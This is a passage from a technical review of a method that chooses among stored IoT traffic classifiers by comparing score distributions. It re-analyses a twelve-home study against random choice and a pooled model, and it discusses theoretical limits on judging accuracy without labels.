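Suppose the new home supplies 100,000 records. The multiplier is about 33,000 for a candidate with 50,000 reference scores and 80,000 for one with 400,000. If the two candidates' scores have changed by the same amount, the second candidate's measured distance is 2.4 times as large, and the rule selects the first because its home produced fewer records.

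This problem is easy to fix by dividing the statistic by the multiplier, or by drawing the same number of reference scores at random for every candidate. The other three measures don't have it in large samples, because more data only brings them closer to a fixed value.

### Two homes and two models

Pashamokhtari and colleagues illustrate the measures by applying the models from homes 3 and 8 to homes 7 and 10. The last column gives each model's accuracy in the new home, taken from a separate comparison of all twelve models in all twelve homes.

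| New home | Model | KS | Wasserstein | Epps–Singleton | Jensen–Shannon | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 5,700 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 5,000 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 57,000 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.007 | 2,100 | 0.12 | 0.76 |

For home 10, all four measures select model 8, which is slightly more accurate. For home 7, three of them select model 3, which is more accurate by nine points, while Epps–Singleton selects model 8.

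The researchers suggest that Epps–Singleton, and to some extent Jensen–Shannon, may put more weight on minor similarities between model 8's two distributions. Unequal amounts of reference data could also produce this result. Dividing by σ could too, because the same small shift counts for more if model 3's scores lie closer together. The published distances don't show which explanation is right.

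How much two models differ in distance is a poor guide to how much they differ in accuracy. In home 10, model 3's distance is 8 times model 8's by Kolmogorov–Smirnov, 27 times by Epps–Singleton and about 1.4 times by Wasserstein, but the models differ in accuracy by two points. In home 7, model 8's distance is about 3 times model 3's by Kolmogorov–Smirnov, but model 8 is nine points less accurate.

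For model 3 in home 10, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is much larger than the Wasserstein distance because many of the scores moved a very short way. The share of scores below some value changed by 40 percentage points, but the scores had to move only about 0.01 on average to turn one distribution into the other.

The results for model 3 are less encouraging. By every measure, it is closer to home 7 than to home 10, and by Kolmogorov–Smirnov it is ten times closer. Yet its accuracy is lower in home 7 (0.69) than in home 10 (0.74). It reached 0.85 in its own home over the same period, so it lost 16 points in home 7, where its scores looked almost unchanged. This conflicts with the rule's assumption that a larger distance indicates a greater loss of accuracy. However, two homes are too few to generalise from, and applying the rule never requires comparing one model across two homes.

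### When the new home has few records

Even if the underlying distribution has not changed, a small sample of new scores will not match the reference exactly. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) describes how this noise affects the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. When there has been no change, the measured distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of new scores. For continuous scores, the noise behaves the same way whatever the distribution.

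If the reference set is very large, the distance due to chance alone will stay below about 1.36/√n in 95% of samples of n records. That limit is 0.14 for 100 records, 0.04 for 1,000 and 0.014 for 10,000. In home 7, chance could explain both model 3's distance of 0.04 and model 8's of 0.13 if the home had supplied only 100 records, but could hardly explain either if it had supplied 10,000.

These figures assume that the records are independent, but flow records usually aren't. A smart plug that contacts its server every minute produces over 1,000 nearly identical records a day, which carry much less information than 1,000 records from different devices and occasions. A month of data helps partly because it covers more occasions.

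The noise in the Wasserstein distance depends on how widely the scores are spread. If all the scores lie within a range of 0.1, a sample of 100 independent records will produce an average distance of up to about 0.004 by chance, which is as large as model 3's distance in home 7. Over a range of 0.5, this average could be five times as large. A candidate with widely spread scores will therefore tend to have a larger distance in a small sample, even if it suits the new home just as well.

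The noise in the Jensen–Shannon distance depends on the number of bins in use. In *A new metric for probability distributions*, Endres and Schindelin (2003) show that a closely related distance behaves like the square root of the chi-squared distance when two distributions are nearly the same. Under the same approximation, chance alone typically produces a distance of 0.06 for 100 records in three bins and 0.13 for 100 records in ten. Narrow bins reveal smaller changes but need more data, so adding bins is not enough to fix the coarse histogram.

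All candidates score the same records, so some of the noise affects them alike. A provider can test how much noise remains by drawing days at random from the new home's data, with replacement, and rerunning the selection rule on each draw. If the selected model keeps changing, there are too few data to separate the candidates. A stable choice could still be wrong, because resampling only shows the effect of random variation.

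### Distances and p-values

Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Epps–Singleton are best known as statistical tests. Each test gives a *p-value*, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution. A small p-value is evidence that the distributions differ.

Goerg and Kaiser recommend Epps–Singleton because it usually has more power than Kolmogorov–Smirnov, meaning it detects a real difference more often. In one of their examples, two groups of ten people tried to control their salivation, and one group heard a tone for each drop. The exact Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave a p-value of 0.035, while Epps–Singleton gave 0.004. Epps–Singleton also works on data that take only certain values, such as shares of a forest's trees, whereas the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes continuous data.

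A test's statistical power matters little with hundreds of thousands of flow records, though it is valuable with a sample of twenty people. An Epps–Singleton statistic above 13.3 is significant at the 1% level. The smallest statistic in the illustration is 2,100, which gives a p-value of around 10⁻⁴⁵³. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds that to zero, so all four combinations of home and model would tie on p-value.

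With less data the p-values would differ, but they would still mix the size of a change with the amount of evidence for it. A candidate with few reference scores could have the highest p-value because there was too little data to show that it didn't fit. There is also no general table of p-values for Wasserstein. *Multiple testing for outlier detection in functional data* (2017) points out that how the statistic varies by chance depends on the underlying distribution, which is unknown. Goerg and Kaiser stress that Epps–Singleton requires independent observations, so repetitive flow records would make its p-values too small.

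Tests make more sense for data streams, where the question is whether an old condition has returned. With a new home, the provider already knows that the distributions differ and needs to know by how much.

### What a single score leaves out

For each record, the classifier produces 24 probabilities, one per device type, and all four measures use only the highest.

The score distributions don't record which class the model predicted. Suppose a model labelled 4% of the records in its own home as coming from a printer, and labels 60% that way in the new home. Something has probably gone wrong, because printers rarely produce that large a share of a home's records. But if the model is as confident in its new predictions as it was in its earlier ones, the score distribution stays the same and every measure gives a distance of zero.

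It also discards all the lower probabilities. A model that gives 0.5 to "camera" and 0.5 to "speaker" receives the same score, 0.5, as a model that gives 0.5 to "camera" and divides the rest evenly among the other 23 types, although the first is split between two devices and the second clearly favours one. The gap between the two highest probabilities would distinguish them, since it is 0 for the first and about 0.48 for the second. The gap is also a single number, so any of the four measures can handle it.

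One could keep information about the predicted class by comparing a separate histogram for each device type. Ten bins for each of 24 types make 240 bins, and most of the bins for rarely used devices would be nearly empty. The measured distance would also change if a household merely used its printer more. One could instead measure the distance for each of the 24 probabilities separately and average the results, as *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* did with image features, but that ignores how the probabilities vary together. Some methods compare whole probability vectors, but this brings back the many dimensions that scores were meant to avoid.

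## How well did the method choose models in twelve homes?

Pashamokhtari and colleagues report in their abstract that the best version of the score-distance rule reached 94% of the accuracy of models chosen with labels in their twelve-home study. Picking models at random reached 92.5% in the same study, and its tables imply that using the pooled model in every home would have reached about 99%.

### The homes and their records

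The 12 households were those of volunteers employed by a Japanese contractor, and included both single people and families. In each home, the study's devices (288 across all homes) used a separate Wi-Fi access point, which kept phones and computers out of the data. The contractor recorded packets inside the homes so that the researchers knew which device each packet belonged to. The researchers then converted the packets into the flow records that a provider would see from outside.

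Some devices produce far more traffic than others. *Quantifying and Managing Impacts of Concept Drifts on IoT Traffic Inference* (Pashamokhtari, Okui and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, lists the number of records for each device type. The Google Nest speaker accounts for almost 2 million of the 6.3 million records, and the three most active types together account for 56%. The bathroom scale has only 2,641 records across all 12 homes and 47 days.

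Differences in how active the devices are could weaken the rule. The study describes accuracy as an average across the 24 types, which suggests that each type counts equally, however few records it has. In a score distribution, each record counts equally, so the busiest devices dominate. The 12 least active types supply about 6% of the records but would make up half of the accuracy figure. A model could fail on several of them and its score histogram would hardly change.

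### Choosing once or every day

The researchers drew five homes at random as the seen homes and treated the other seven as unseen. This gave them five per-environment models and one pooled model as candidates. They repeated this for ten random splits.

*Static selection* chooses a model for each unseen home once, using that home's data from the first 30 days, and keeps it for the 17-day test period. *Daily selection*, called "dynamic" in the study, chooses again each day, using about a month of data.

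As a benchmark for the rule, the researchers also chose models using the unseen homes' true labels. They call the model that did best on earlier data the "ideal" model, but it may not do best later because conditions can change. In nine of the ten splits, the best model for at least one unseen home differed between the first month and the test period. Pashamokhtari explains in his thesis that a model chosen without labels can therefore sometimes beat the "ideal" one.

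The average accuracies with labels were:

| Choice | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best per-environment model, chosen once | 0.783 |
| Best of all six candidates, chosen once | 0.816 |
| Best of all six candidates, chosen daily | 0.826 |
| Always the pooled model (no choice needed) | 0.818 |

A provider that obtained a month of labels from every new home and used them to choose a model once would have gained nothing over the pooled model. Using labels to choose a model each day would have gained less than one percentage point. The study's conclusion reports "improving the baseline inference by 20%", but this is the share of days on which the labels led to choosing a per-environment model instead of the pooled one.

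Even the small gain from choosing daily is uncertain. When the averages for the 12 homes are added up, the daily choice was more accurate than the static one on about 17 days, by 0.004 on average, and less accurate on about 11, by 0.002 on average. The two were equally accurate on about 146 other days. These figures imply an overall gain of less than 0.001, far below the 0.010 difference between 0.816 and 0.826. Part of that difference may come from how the researchers averaged, because the 0.826 is an average of daily accuracies.

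### The rule against random choice

The *accuracy ratio* is the accuracy of the selected model divided by that of the model chosen with labels. For the random baseline, the researchers picked one of the six candidates at random for each unseen home. The average ratios over the ten splits were:

| Method | Daily selection | Static selection |
|---|---|---|
| Epps–Singleton | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.933 | 0.945 |
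| Random choice | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.923 | 0.924 |
| Wasserstein | 0.912 | 0.925 |

Two of the four distance measures did better than choosing a model at random, and the other two did worse. The headline figure comes from the measure that did best under daily selection, but a different measure did best under static selection. Someone picking a measure beforehand could expect about the average of the four, which is 0.927 for daily selection, compared with 0.925 for random choice, and 0.934 for static selection, compared with 0.933.

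When models were selected daily, Epps–Singleton, the best measure, did 0.015 better than random choice. Models chosen using labels did 0.075 better than random choice, so Epps–Singleton closed about a fifth of that gap.

The study does not test whether this gain could be due to chance, but its results for individual splits allow a t-test. Epps–Singleton did better than random choice in six splits and worse in four. The differences range from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.065, and their mean of 0.015 has a standard error of about 0.010. That gives a t-value of about 1.5 with nine degrees of freedom. If the two methods were equally good, a mean difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 18% of the time.

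This calculation treats the ten splits as independent, but they reuse the same 12 homes. On average, two random splits share about four of their seven unseen homes. An unusual home can therefore affect many of the results, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the standard error.

Most of Kolmogorov–Smirnov's average gain over random choice comes from the tenth split, where the gain was 0.065 under daily selection and 0.100 under static selection. Without that split, the average falls to about 0.001 for daily selection and 0.002 for static selection.

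### Five candidates or six?

The random baseline could pick the pooled model, which was the strongest candidate, but the rule may not have been able to. The study describes the rule as choosing only among per-environment models, while the headings of its results tables refer to all six candidates. If the rule chose from only five models, random choice had an advantage.

In the comparison of all 12 models in all 12 homes, accuracy averages 0.754 across the 132 combinations of a model and a home other than its own. Dividing this by 0.826, the accuracy when labels are used to choose the model, gives a ratio of about 0.913 for a random choice among per-environment models. Epps–Singleton would then beat chance by 0.027 instead of 0.015, while Wasserstein would be no better than chance.

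Even a perfect choice among five models would also have gained little. Averaged over every possible set of five seen homes, the most accurate per-environment model in the test period scores about 0.797 in an unseen home, only about four points better than a random choice. On this reading, Epps–Singleton achieved about half of the possible gain, and the four measures averaged about a quarter. That would be modest evidence that score distances carry some information about which per-environment model to use.

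### The rule against the pooled model

The study reports the rule's results as ratios and the pooled model's as plain accuracies, so it never compares them directly. Multiplying each split's ratio by the accuracy of the label-chosen models in that split gives an accuracy that can be compared with the pooled model's. This assumes both tables use the same label-chosen accuracies.

| Method, with daily selection | Average accuracy |
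|---|---|
| Chosen with labels | 0.826 |
| Always the pooled model | 0.818 |
| Epps–Singleton | 0.776 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.770 |
| Random choice among six | 0.764 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.762 |
| Wasserstein | 0.753 |

The pooled model has a ratio of 0.99 and is about four points more accurate than the best version of the rule, which is about one point more accurate than random choice. The pooled model beats all four distance measures in eight of the ten splits. It loses only to Jensen–Shannon in the third split and only to Kolmogorov–Smirnov in the tenth.

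Two checks support the assumption behind this comparison. First, the study also reports how much accuracy each method lost compared with the label-chosen models, and those losses agree with the table to within 0.01. Second, in the cross-home results, five models average 0.754 and a pooled model scores 0.818, so choosing among the six at random should give about 0.765, close to the 0.764 in the table.

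The conclusion is the same under static selection, where the doubt about daily averages doesn't apply. Under static selection, the pooled model is as accurate as the label-chosen models, with a ratio of about 1.00, and it beats all four measures in nine splits.

In half of the splits, the researchers found unseen homes where a per-environment model did better than the pooled model. They argue that a provider with thousands of customers would therefore do best with a method that can choose between the two kinds of model. This is reasonable if the method can recognise the homes where a per-environment model is better. But the gains in their examples are small, and a wrong choice can lose more than a right one gains.

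### One split in detail

The paper names the homes in its second split. The seen homes were 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9, so the cross-home results show what each per-environment model would have achieved in the unseen ones:

| New home | Model 1 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 7 | Model 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
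| 8 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 11 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 12 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Choosing the best model in every row would give an average accuracy of 0.82, and choosing at random would give 0.78. The four distance measures reached between 0.76 and 0.78, so in this split they did no better than choosing at random among the five models. The pooled model reached 0.83. In home 2, though, model 9 had an accuracy of 0.860 and the pooled model 0.822, so a good selection rule could have gained almost four percentage points over the pooled model.

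The provider could have found model 9 without any data from the new homes. It has labels from all five seen homes, so it can test each model in the other four. Model 9 has the highest average, at 0.77, followed by model 4 at 0.75. Using model 9 in all seven unseen homes would have given 0.81, and model 4 would have given 0.79, both better than the distance measures achieved.

These figures come from the test period, and a real provider would have to run the test on earlier data. A single split is also weak evidence. But the method is simple and uses only labels the provider already has, so it would have been a stronger baseline than random choice.

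### Is the closest model the best one?

The rule assumes that the model from the most similar environment will be the most accurate. A home should resemble itself a few weeks earlier more closely than it resembles any other environment, so each home's own model should be the most accurate there.

In ten of the twelve homes, the home's own model was the most accurate, although in one of them another model tied with it. The clearest exception is home 5, where the home's own model had an accuracy of 0.78. Eight of the eleven models from other homes did better, and model 11 reached 0.89. In home 12, three other models did better than the home's own, by up to four points. The study does not report the score distances for these combinations, so the rule might have chosen model 11 in home 5. But if it had correctly matched home 5 to its own model, accuracy would have been eleven points lower than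 with model 11.

A model can come from a similar home and still be weak because its training data were poor or too uniform. Model 5 averages only 0.72 in other people's homes. Model 9 averages 0.79 in other homes, the highest of the 12 models, even though it scored the lowest in its own home (0.72) and lost the most accuracy between the two periods. Home 9 was difficult for every model, and models from other homes averaged 0.64 there.

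How well models transfer also depends on the direction. Model 4 has an accuracy of 0.84 in home 5, but model 5 has only 0.57 in home 4. Measures such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Wasserstein give the same distance between the two homes' data in both directions, so they could not predict this difference. The score-distance rule could, because it uses a different model in each direction, but only if model 5's scores change noticeably in home 4.

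Accuracy depended more on the home than on the model. The average accuracy of models from other homes ranged from 0.62 in home 4 to 0.85 in home 11, while each model's average accuracy across homes other than its own ranged only from 0.72 to 0.79. A hard home lowers the accuracy of both the selected model and the model chosen using labels, so dividing one by the other removes most of this effect. This helps explain why even random choice had a ratio above 0.9.

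### Why the F1 results look better

The paper also claims that the selected models reached 99% of the label-chosen models' *F1 score*. In this study, the F1 score measures how well a model draws up the list of devices in a home. It combines *precision*, the share of listed device types that are really there, with *recall*, the share of the home's device types that are on the list:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

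| Method | F1 ratio, daily selection | F1 ratio, static selection |
|---|---|---|
| Epps–Singleton | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Wasserstein | 0.990 | 1.001 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.990 | 0.997 |
| Random choice | 0.988 | 0.996 |

Random choice comes last in both columns, which is slight evidence for the rule. But the differences are tiny, and the order changes between static and daily selection. Wasserstein comes first for static selection but had the lowest accuracy ratio for daily selection.

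The study's design makes high F1 scores easy to reach. Every home had all 24 device types, so a model could hardly list an absent type, except perhaps on a day when a device produced no records. Precision is therefore close to 1, and the F1 score depends almost entirely on recall. A home also produces many records, so a model has many chances to identify each device at least once.

A model with perfect precision that misses one of the 24 types has an F1 score of 0.979, so the gap of 0.004 between Epps–Singleton and random choice amounts to about a fifth of a device per home. A provider that wants to warn customers about insecure cameras may care more about the list of devices than about accuracy on individual records. In these homes, the choice of model hardly affected how accurate that list was.

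### How far the results carry over

Real households own different devices, including many that no classifier has trained on. Because all 12 homes had the same 24 types of device, the study could not test how well the rule works when a device is missing or unfamiliar. False alarms would also be more common in ordinary homes, so the F1 scores would probably be lower.

The number of seen homes may matter too. The researchers used five because fewer gave too little data, and they did not try more. With 500 seen homes, a new home would be more likely to have a close match, which would help the rule. But the pooled model would also have 100 times as many homes to learn from, and the rule would have 500 candidates to tell apart.

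The researchers say their approach also works with algorithms other than random forests, such as neural networks, but they did not test any. Another type of model's scores may change differently in a new environment, which could make the rule work better or worse.

### Later work

*Efficient Model Repository for Entity Resolution* (2024) reports a related experiment in entity resolution, the task of deciding which database records describe the same thing, such as two listings for one laptop. Its method stores trained models and picks one for a new matching problem by measuring how similar that problem is to earlier ones. The experiment doesn't test the score-distance rule, because the method compares the problems themselves rather than a model's change in confidence.

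The experiment includes two of the distance measures used in the twelve-home study, Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Wasserstein. Kolmogorov–Smirnov was reliable across datasets, as was a test that trains a classifier to tell two datasets apart. Wasserstein gave strong results on one dataset of computer products but inconsistent results on another collection. Kolmogorov–Smirnov also did better than Wasserstein in the twelve-home study, but the tasks differ too much for this to count as a replication.

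Several of the twelve-home researchers have since taken a different approach. In *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026) describe the 2023 study's strategies as having "limited efficacy". They object that choosing among stored models by score similarity cannot handle kinds of change that none of the models was trained on. They instead keep one classifier and retrain it with a limited number of new labels.

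Their data cover one laboratory over more than two years, so they show changes over time but not differences between homes. The performance of a random forest trained on the last three months of 2021 began to decline around the middle of 2022 and partly recovered in late 2023. Performance showed no significant drop for six of the 21 device types, declined overall for eleven, and recovered at times for four.

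Two devices show that a change in the data need not reduce accuracy. In the first week after training, a Philips lighting hub produced only some of the kinds of traffic it had produced before. The measured distance between the old and new data would have been clearly above zero, yet the classifier still recognised almost all of the hub's records. Another hub became hard to recognise in February 2023 and easy again in August, when its traffic had settled into a pattern that differed from the original but that the classifier happened to get right.

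Azizi and colleagues use these cases to argue against comparing whole distributions of inputs. Their objection applies less to comparing scores, which may stay the same when the inputs change harmlessly. But scores can change without any loss of accuracy. If the lighting hub had dropped only the traffic that the classifier was least sure about, the classifier's average score would have risen, and so would the distance between the score distributions.

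A larger test of the rule should now be possible. The 2024 poster *Understanding and Managing Changes in IoT Device Behaviors*, by Azizi, Okui and colleagues, lists data from 25 real smart homes, about twice as many as in the 2023 study. With that many homes, researchers could vary the number of seen homes and still have enough unseen ones to compare the rule with the pooled model.

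## When do matching scores hide a bad model?

A model's scores depend only on its inputs, while its accuracy also depends on the labels. Suppose a two-class classifier is right about every record in a seen environment, and a new environment has the same records with the two labels swapped. The classifier gives every record the same score in both environments, so the distance between the score distributions is zero by any measure, but its accuracy falls from 1 to 0. The firmware update described earlier, which swapped the traffic of smart plugs and light bulbs, would have this effect on a classifier that had told the two apart perfectly.

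Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) describe the general problem in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*. If the inputs have the same distribution in both environments, anyone who sees only the inputs will estimate that accuracy has not changed. But the labels for those inputs could be anything, so the error in that estimate can be as large as possible.

Choosing between models might seem easier than estimating accuracy, because a loss that all candidates share does not affect the choice. Take two classifiers, f and g, that disagree on a share D of the records. Where they agree, they are right or wrong together, so

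accuracy(f) − accuracy(g) = D · (r_f − r_g)

where r_f and r_g are the shares of the disagreements in which f and g are right. If they disagree on 20% of the records and f is right in three quarters of those cases and g in the rest, f leads by 10 points. Now change the labels of those records only, so that g's prediction is correct wherever f's was, and the other way round. This puts g ahead by 10 points without altering a single score. Any rule that looks only at scores makes the same choice in both cases, and in one of them it is wrong. The same holds for a longer list of candidates, since the true labels could coincide with the predictions of any one of them.

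Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of this limit. They assume that the distribution of labelled data in the old environment and the distribution of inputs in the new one are known exactly. Without further assumptions, these distributions determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier in the new environment if and only if they determine P(Y | X) there.

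Anyone who knows P(Y | X) can calculate a classifier's accuracy by averaging the probability that each prediction is right. But if two different versions of P(Y | X) both fit what is known, some classifiers have an accuracy that can't be determined. One example is the classifier that predicts, for each input, the class whose probability under the first version exceeds its probability under the second by the most. This classifier is more accurate if the first version is true. P(Y | X) also gives the best possible predictor, which picks the most probable class for each input, so in this sense identifying accuracy is as hard as identifying the best predictor.

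The theorem covers all classifiers at once, but a provider with two candidates only needs to know which is right more often where they disagree, which is much less than the whole of P(Y | X). The label swap shows that unlabelled data do not settle this question either.

### Similar inputs are not enough

The label swap is a case of concept shift, a change in the relation from input to label. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that assuming this relation stays the same is not enough to avoid the problem. Domain adaptation means using labelled data from one environment and unlabelled data from another to get a classifier for the second. Selecting a stored model by its scores and then deploying it fits this description, so the paper's results also apply to the score-distance rule.

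One of their examples, slightly adapted, places 1,000 evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points form the old environment and have the correct label 0, while the even-numbered points form the new environment and have the correct label 1. No point occurs in both environments, so no input changes its label and covariate shift holds. Any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of the old points as of the new ones, so the inputs in the two environments also have similar distributions. Suppose a classifier must answer 1 below a single threshold and 0 above it. It can label every old point correctly only by answering 0 everywhere, which makes it wrong about every new point. If its score rises steadily along the line, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between its old and new scores is only 0.002.

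The earlier limit, that 5% of unfamiliar records can change accuracy by at most 0.05, doesn't apply here because it assumed that the other 95% had the same distribution as before. In this example every input is new, and the two sets look alike only when compared over intervals of the line.

Ben-David and colleagues consider three assumptions: covariate shift, similar inputs (any two classifiers from the chosen family disagree about equally often in both environments), and the existence of a classifier in the family with a low error in both. They prove that covariate shift and just one of the other two are not enough to guarantee a low error in the new environment. For each of these pairs, they construct environments that satisfy both assumptions as closely as one likes. For any method and any amount of data, there is then a labelling of the new environment for which the method has an error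 of at least one half with a probability of at least one half.

The proof uses two labellings that agree on the old data and give opposite labels to every point in the new data. The method receives the same input in both cases, so it returns the same classifier. That classifier's error rates on the new data under the two labellings add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

Any classifier's error changes little between two environments if their inputs are similar and some single classifier does well in both, even when the covariate shift assumption fails. The change is at most the distance between the two input distributions plus λ, the smallest combined error that one classifier can reach across both environments. The distance can be estimated from unlabelled data, but λ depends on the new labels. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), quantifying λ usually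 requires at least some labelled data from the new environment.

The survey also covers a 2012 result that holds even under much easier conditions. The only two candidates are a classifier that always answers 0 and one that always answers 1. One of them is perfect in the new environment, and a single label from there would show which. The inputs are also similar, and each is at least half as common in the old data as in the new. Even so, any method that uses no new labels needs a number of records that grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs. If 22 features with ten bins each give 10²² possible flow records, such a method needs about 77 billion records to have an error of at most 10% in at least 90% of cases.

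### Assumptions that make the choice possible

Some further assumptions do determine accuracy. One is covariate shift together with overlap, which means that every kind of input in the new environment also occurs in the old one. P(Y | X) then carries over, and with enough labelled data from the old environment

new accuracy = average of w(x) · c(x, y) over the old labelled records

where c is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and w(x) is how many times more probable the input x is in the new environment. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this method, called importance weighting, and notes that research on estimating performance has mostly relied on strong assumptions about where the change comes from. The interleaved points violate overlap, because the new inputs never occur in the old data. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant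 Representations* (2019) likewise treats overlap, which it calls sufficient support, as an assumption separate from covariate shift.

Label shift also makes accuracy identifiable if the classes differ enough. Chen and colleagues propose a more general assumption, *sparse joint shift*, in which the joint distribution of the labels and a few features may change, but the distribution of the remaining features given those stays the same. Their example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. Two years later, more customers leave in some states and fewer in others, but customers with the same state and outcome look the same as before. Under this assumption, the unlabelled data determine the new joint distribution if the remaining features differ enough between the classes. This guarantee fails if more than half of the features can shift, so at most 14 of the 28 features in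 a flow record could. A firmware update that changes packet sizes, counts and timing at once might well shift more than that.

None of these assumptions leads to the score-distance rule. Someone who accepts one of them can estimate each candidate's accuracy and deploy the candidate with the highest estimate, without comparing how much the candidates' scores have changed. It is also hard to know which assumption to accept, because unlabelled data can reveal a lack of overlap but cannot show that P(Y | X) has stayed the same. Chen and colleagues warn that a method designed for one kind of shift may give inaccurate results under another.

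### Models whose scores do not move

The football forecaster who always gives the home team 60% has a distance of zero everywhere. So does any other model that outputs one constant score, and it therefore beats every candidate whose scores move at all. (Epps–Singleton is an exception, since it does not work on constant scores.)

The provider could exclude useless models of this kind by requiring a minimum accuracy at home, but a model with a constant score can still predict well. Replacing all of a candidate's scores with 1, while keeping its predictions, leaves its accuracy unchanged and makes its distance zero. Since this works for every candidate, the rule can be made to pick any of them, including the worst that passes the accuracy check. Something similar can happen by accident when a model fits easy home data very closely, because it may then give nearly all its predictions a score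 close to 1, both at home and elsewhere.

A more realistic problem is that the rule favours models that do not react to a change. Suppose that two models have an accuracy of 0.95 at home and give every prediction there a score of 0.95. Model A uses only the sizes of packets, while model B also uses their timing. In the new home, 20% of the records come from a new kind of camera whose packets are the size of a speaker's but have a camera's timing. Model A labels these cameras as speakers and still gives each prediction a score of 0.95. In model B, the two clues conflict, so its score for these records drops to 0.55, and it gets 55% of them right.

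| Model | Distance W | Mean score in the new home | Accuracy in the new home |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (sizes only) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| B (sizes and timing) | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The rule selects A, which is 11 points less accurate than B. B is still calibrated, and its distance is larger because its scores correctly reflect the harder records.

Insensitivity to a change in the data can also be an advantage. If a slow connection in the new home changed the timing of every device, a model that ignored timing would keep both its scores and its accuracy. Comparing score distributions can't distinguish a model that ignores an irrelevant change from one that misses an important change.

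A similar problem arises in domain adaptation, where many methods train a network so that its internal features have the same distribution in both environments. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* argues that matching the distributions does not measure what information the features have lost. In the extreme case, a network that turns every input into the same number produces a perfect match. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the features match and the error in the old environment is small, but the classifier still fails in the new one.

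### Confident mistakes

The distance can also stay small because a classifier is confident about inputs unlike any it has trained on. Kharuk (2026), in *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics*, points out that a network's output doesn't show when an input lies outside the region its training data covers.

A random forest can give ordinary scores to data unlike its training data, because its trees compare features with fixed thresholds and treat all values beyond the last threshold alike. If no tree has a threshold for flow size above one megabyte, a two-megabyte flow and a two-gigabyte flow that are otherwise identical end up in the same leaf of every tree. They get the same score, even if the training data contained nothing like the larger flow.

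Other classifiers can give strange inputs higher scores than ordinary ones. Logistic regression, a simple classifier for two classes, calculates its score as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z grows with the distance from the boundary between the classes. At z = 2 the score is 0.88, and at z = 4 it is 0.98. An input far from all the training data may also be far from the boundary, and then it gets a score close to 1. The score-distance rule can help detect such inputs because it counts a rise in confidence as a change, but scores that were already close to 1 have little room to rise.

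Confident mistakes increase a model's overconfidence, b, the term in the earlier inequality that can't be measured without labels. If b rose equally for every candidate, the choice between them would not change. But in the twelve homes, the best per-environment model was only about four points better than a random one, so a small difference between candidates in how b changes would be enough to reverse their order.

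*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier research which found that calibration gets worse when conditions change, even where models keep part of their accuracy. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues write in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) that deep networks tend to give probabilities that are too high, and that unequal class sizes often make this worse. They correct for this by calibrating each class separately. Class sizes were very unequal in the twelve homes.

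In Kharuk's study, choosing models by their stability favoured the wrong ones. He simulated a nine-station detector that records the particle showers set off by cosmic rays, and trained networks to estimate the energy of each ray. He trained them on one set of simulated events and then applied them to "experimental" events, which he also simulated but with different physics and a different detector response. He had to choose how strongly to adapt the networks to the new events without using the true energies, so he checked several label-free signals against how well each setting recovered the true energy distribution.

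One of Kharuk's signals was how little a network's predictions changed when he altered the inputs in ways that should not affect the energy. This stability had a rank correlation of between −0.4 and −0.7 with the quality of the results, so the more stable networks tended to be worse. He explains that "a confidently biased model is perfectly stable". A network that predicts a narrow, wrong range of energies will return the same range however the inputs vary.

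Another signal, closer in form to the score-distance rule, measured how far apart the simulated and experimental events lay inside the network, comparing only events with similar predicted energies. It ranked the adapted networks fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77. But the unadapted network, which Kharuk had left out of the ranking, had the worst results and the smallest distance. Its predictions were so far off that it grouped events of different energies together, and within those groups the simulated and experimental events looked alike.

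The study shows that choosing the model with the smallest distance can select the worst one, even when the data were not designed to make that choice fail. It does not test the rule, because neither signal compares score distributions. It also used a toy simulation, and its networks estimated a quantity instead of choosing a class.

### Large distances without any loss

The opposite error is to reject a model whose scores have changed but whose accuracy has not. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) calls a shift harmful if a model's expected loss rises well above its normal level. By this definition, a large shift can be harmless. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on moderating toxic comments, makes the same point about inputs and predictions, either of which can drift without any loss of performance.

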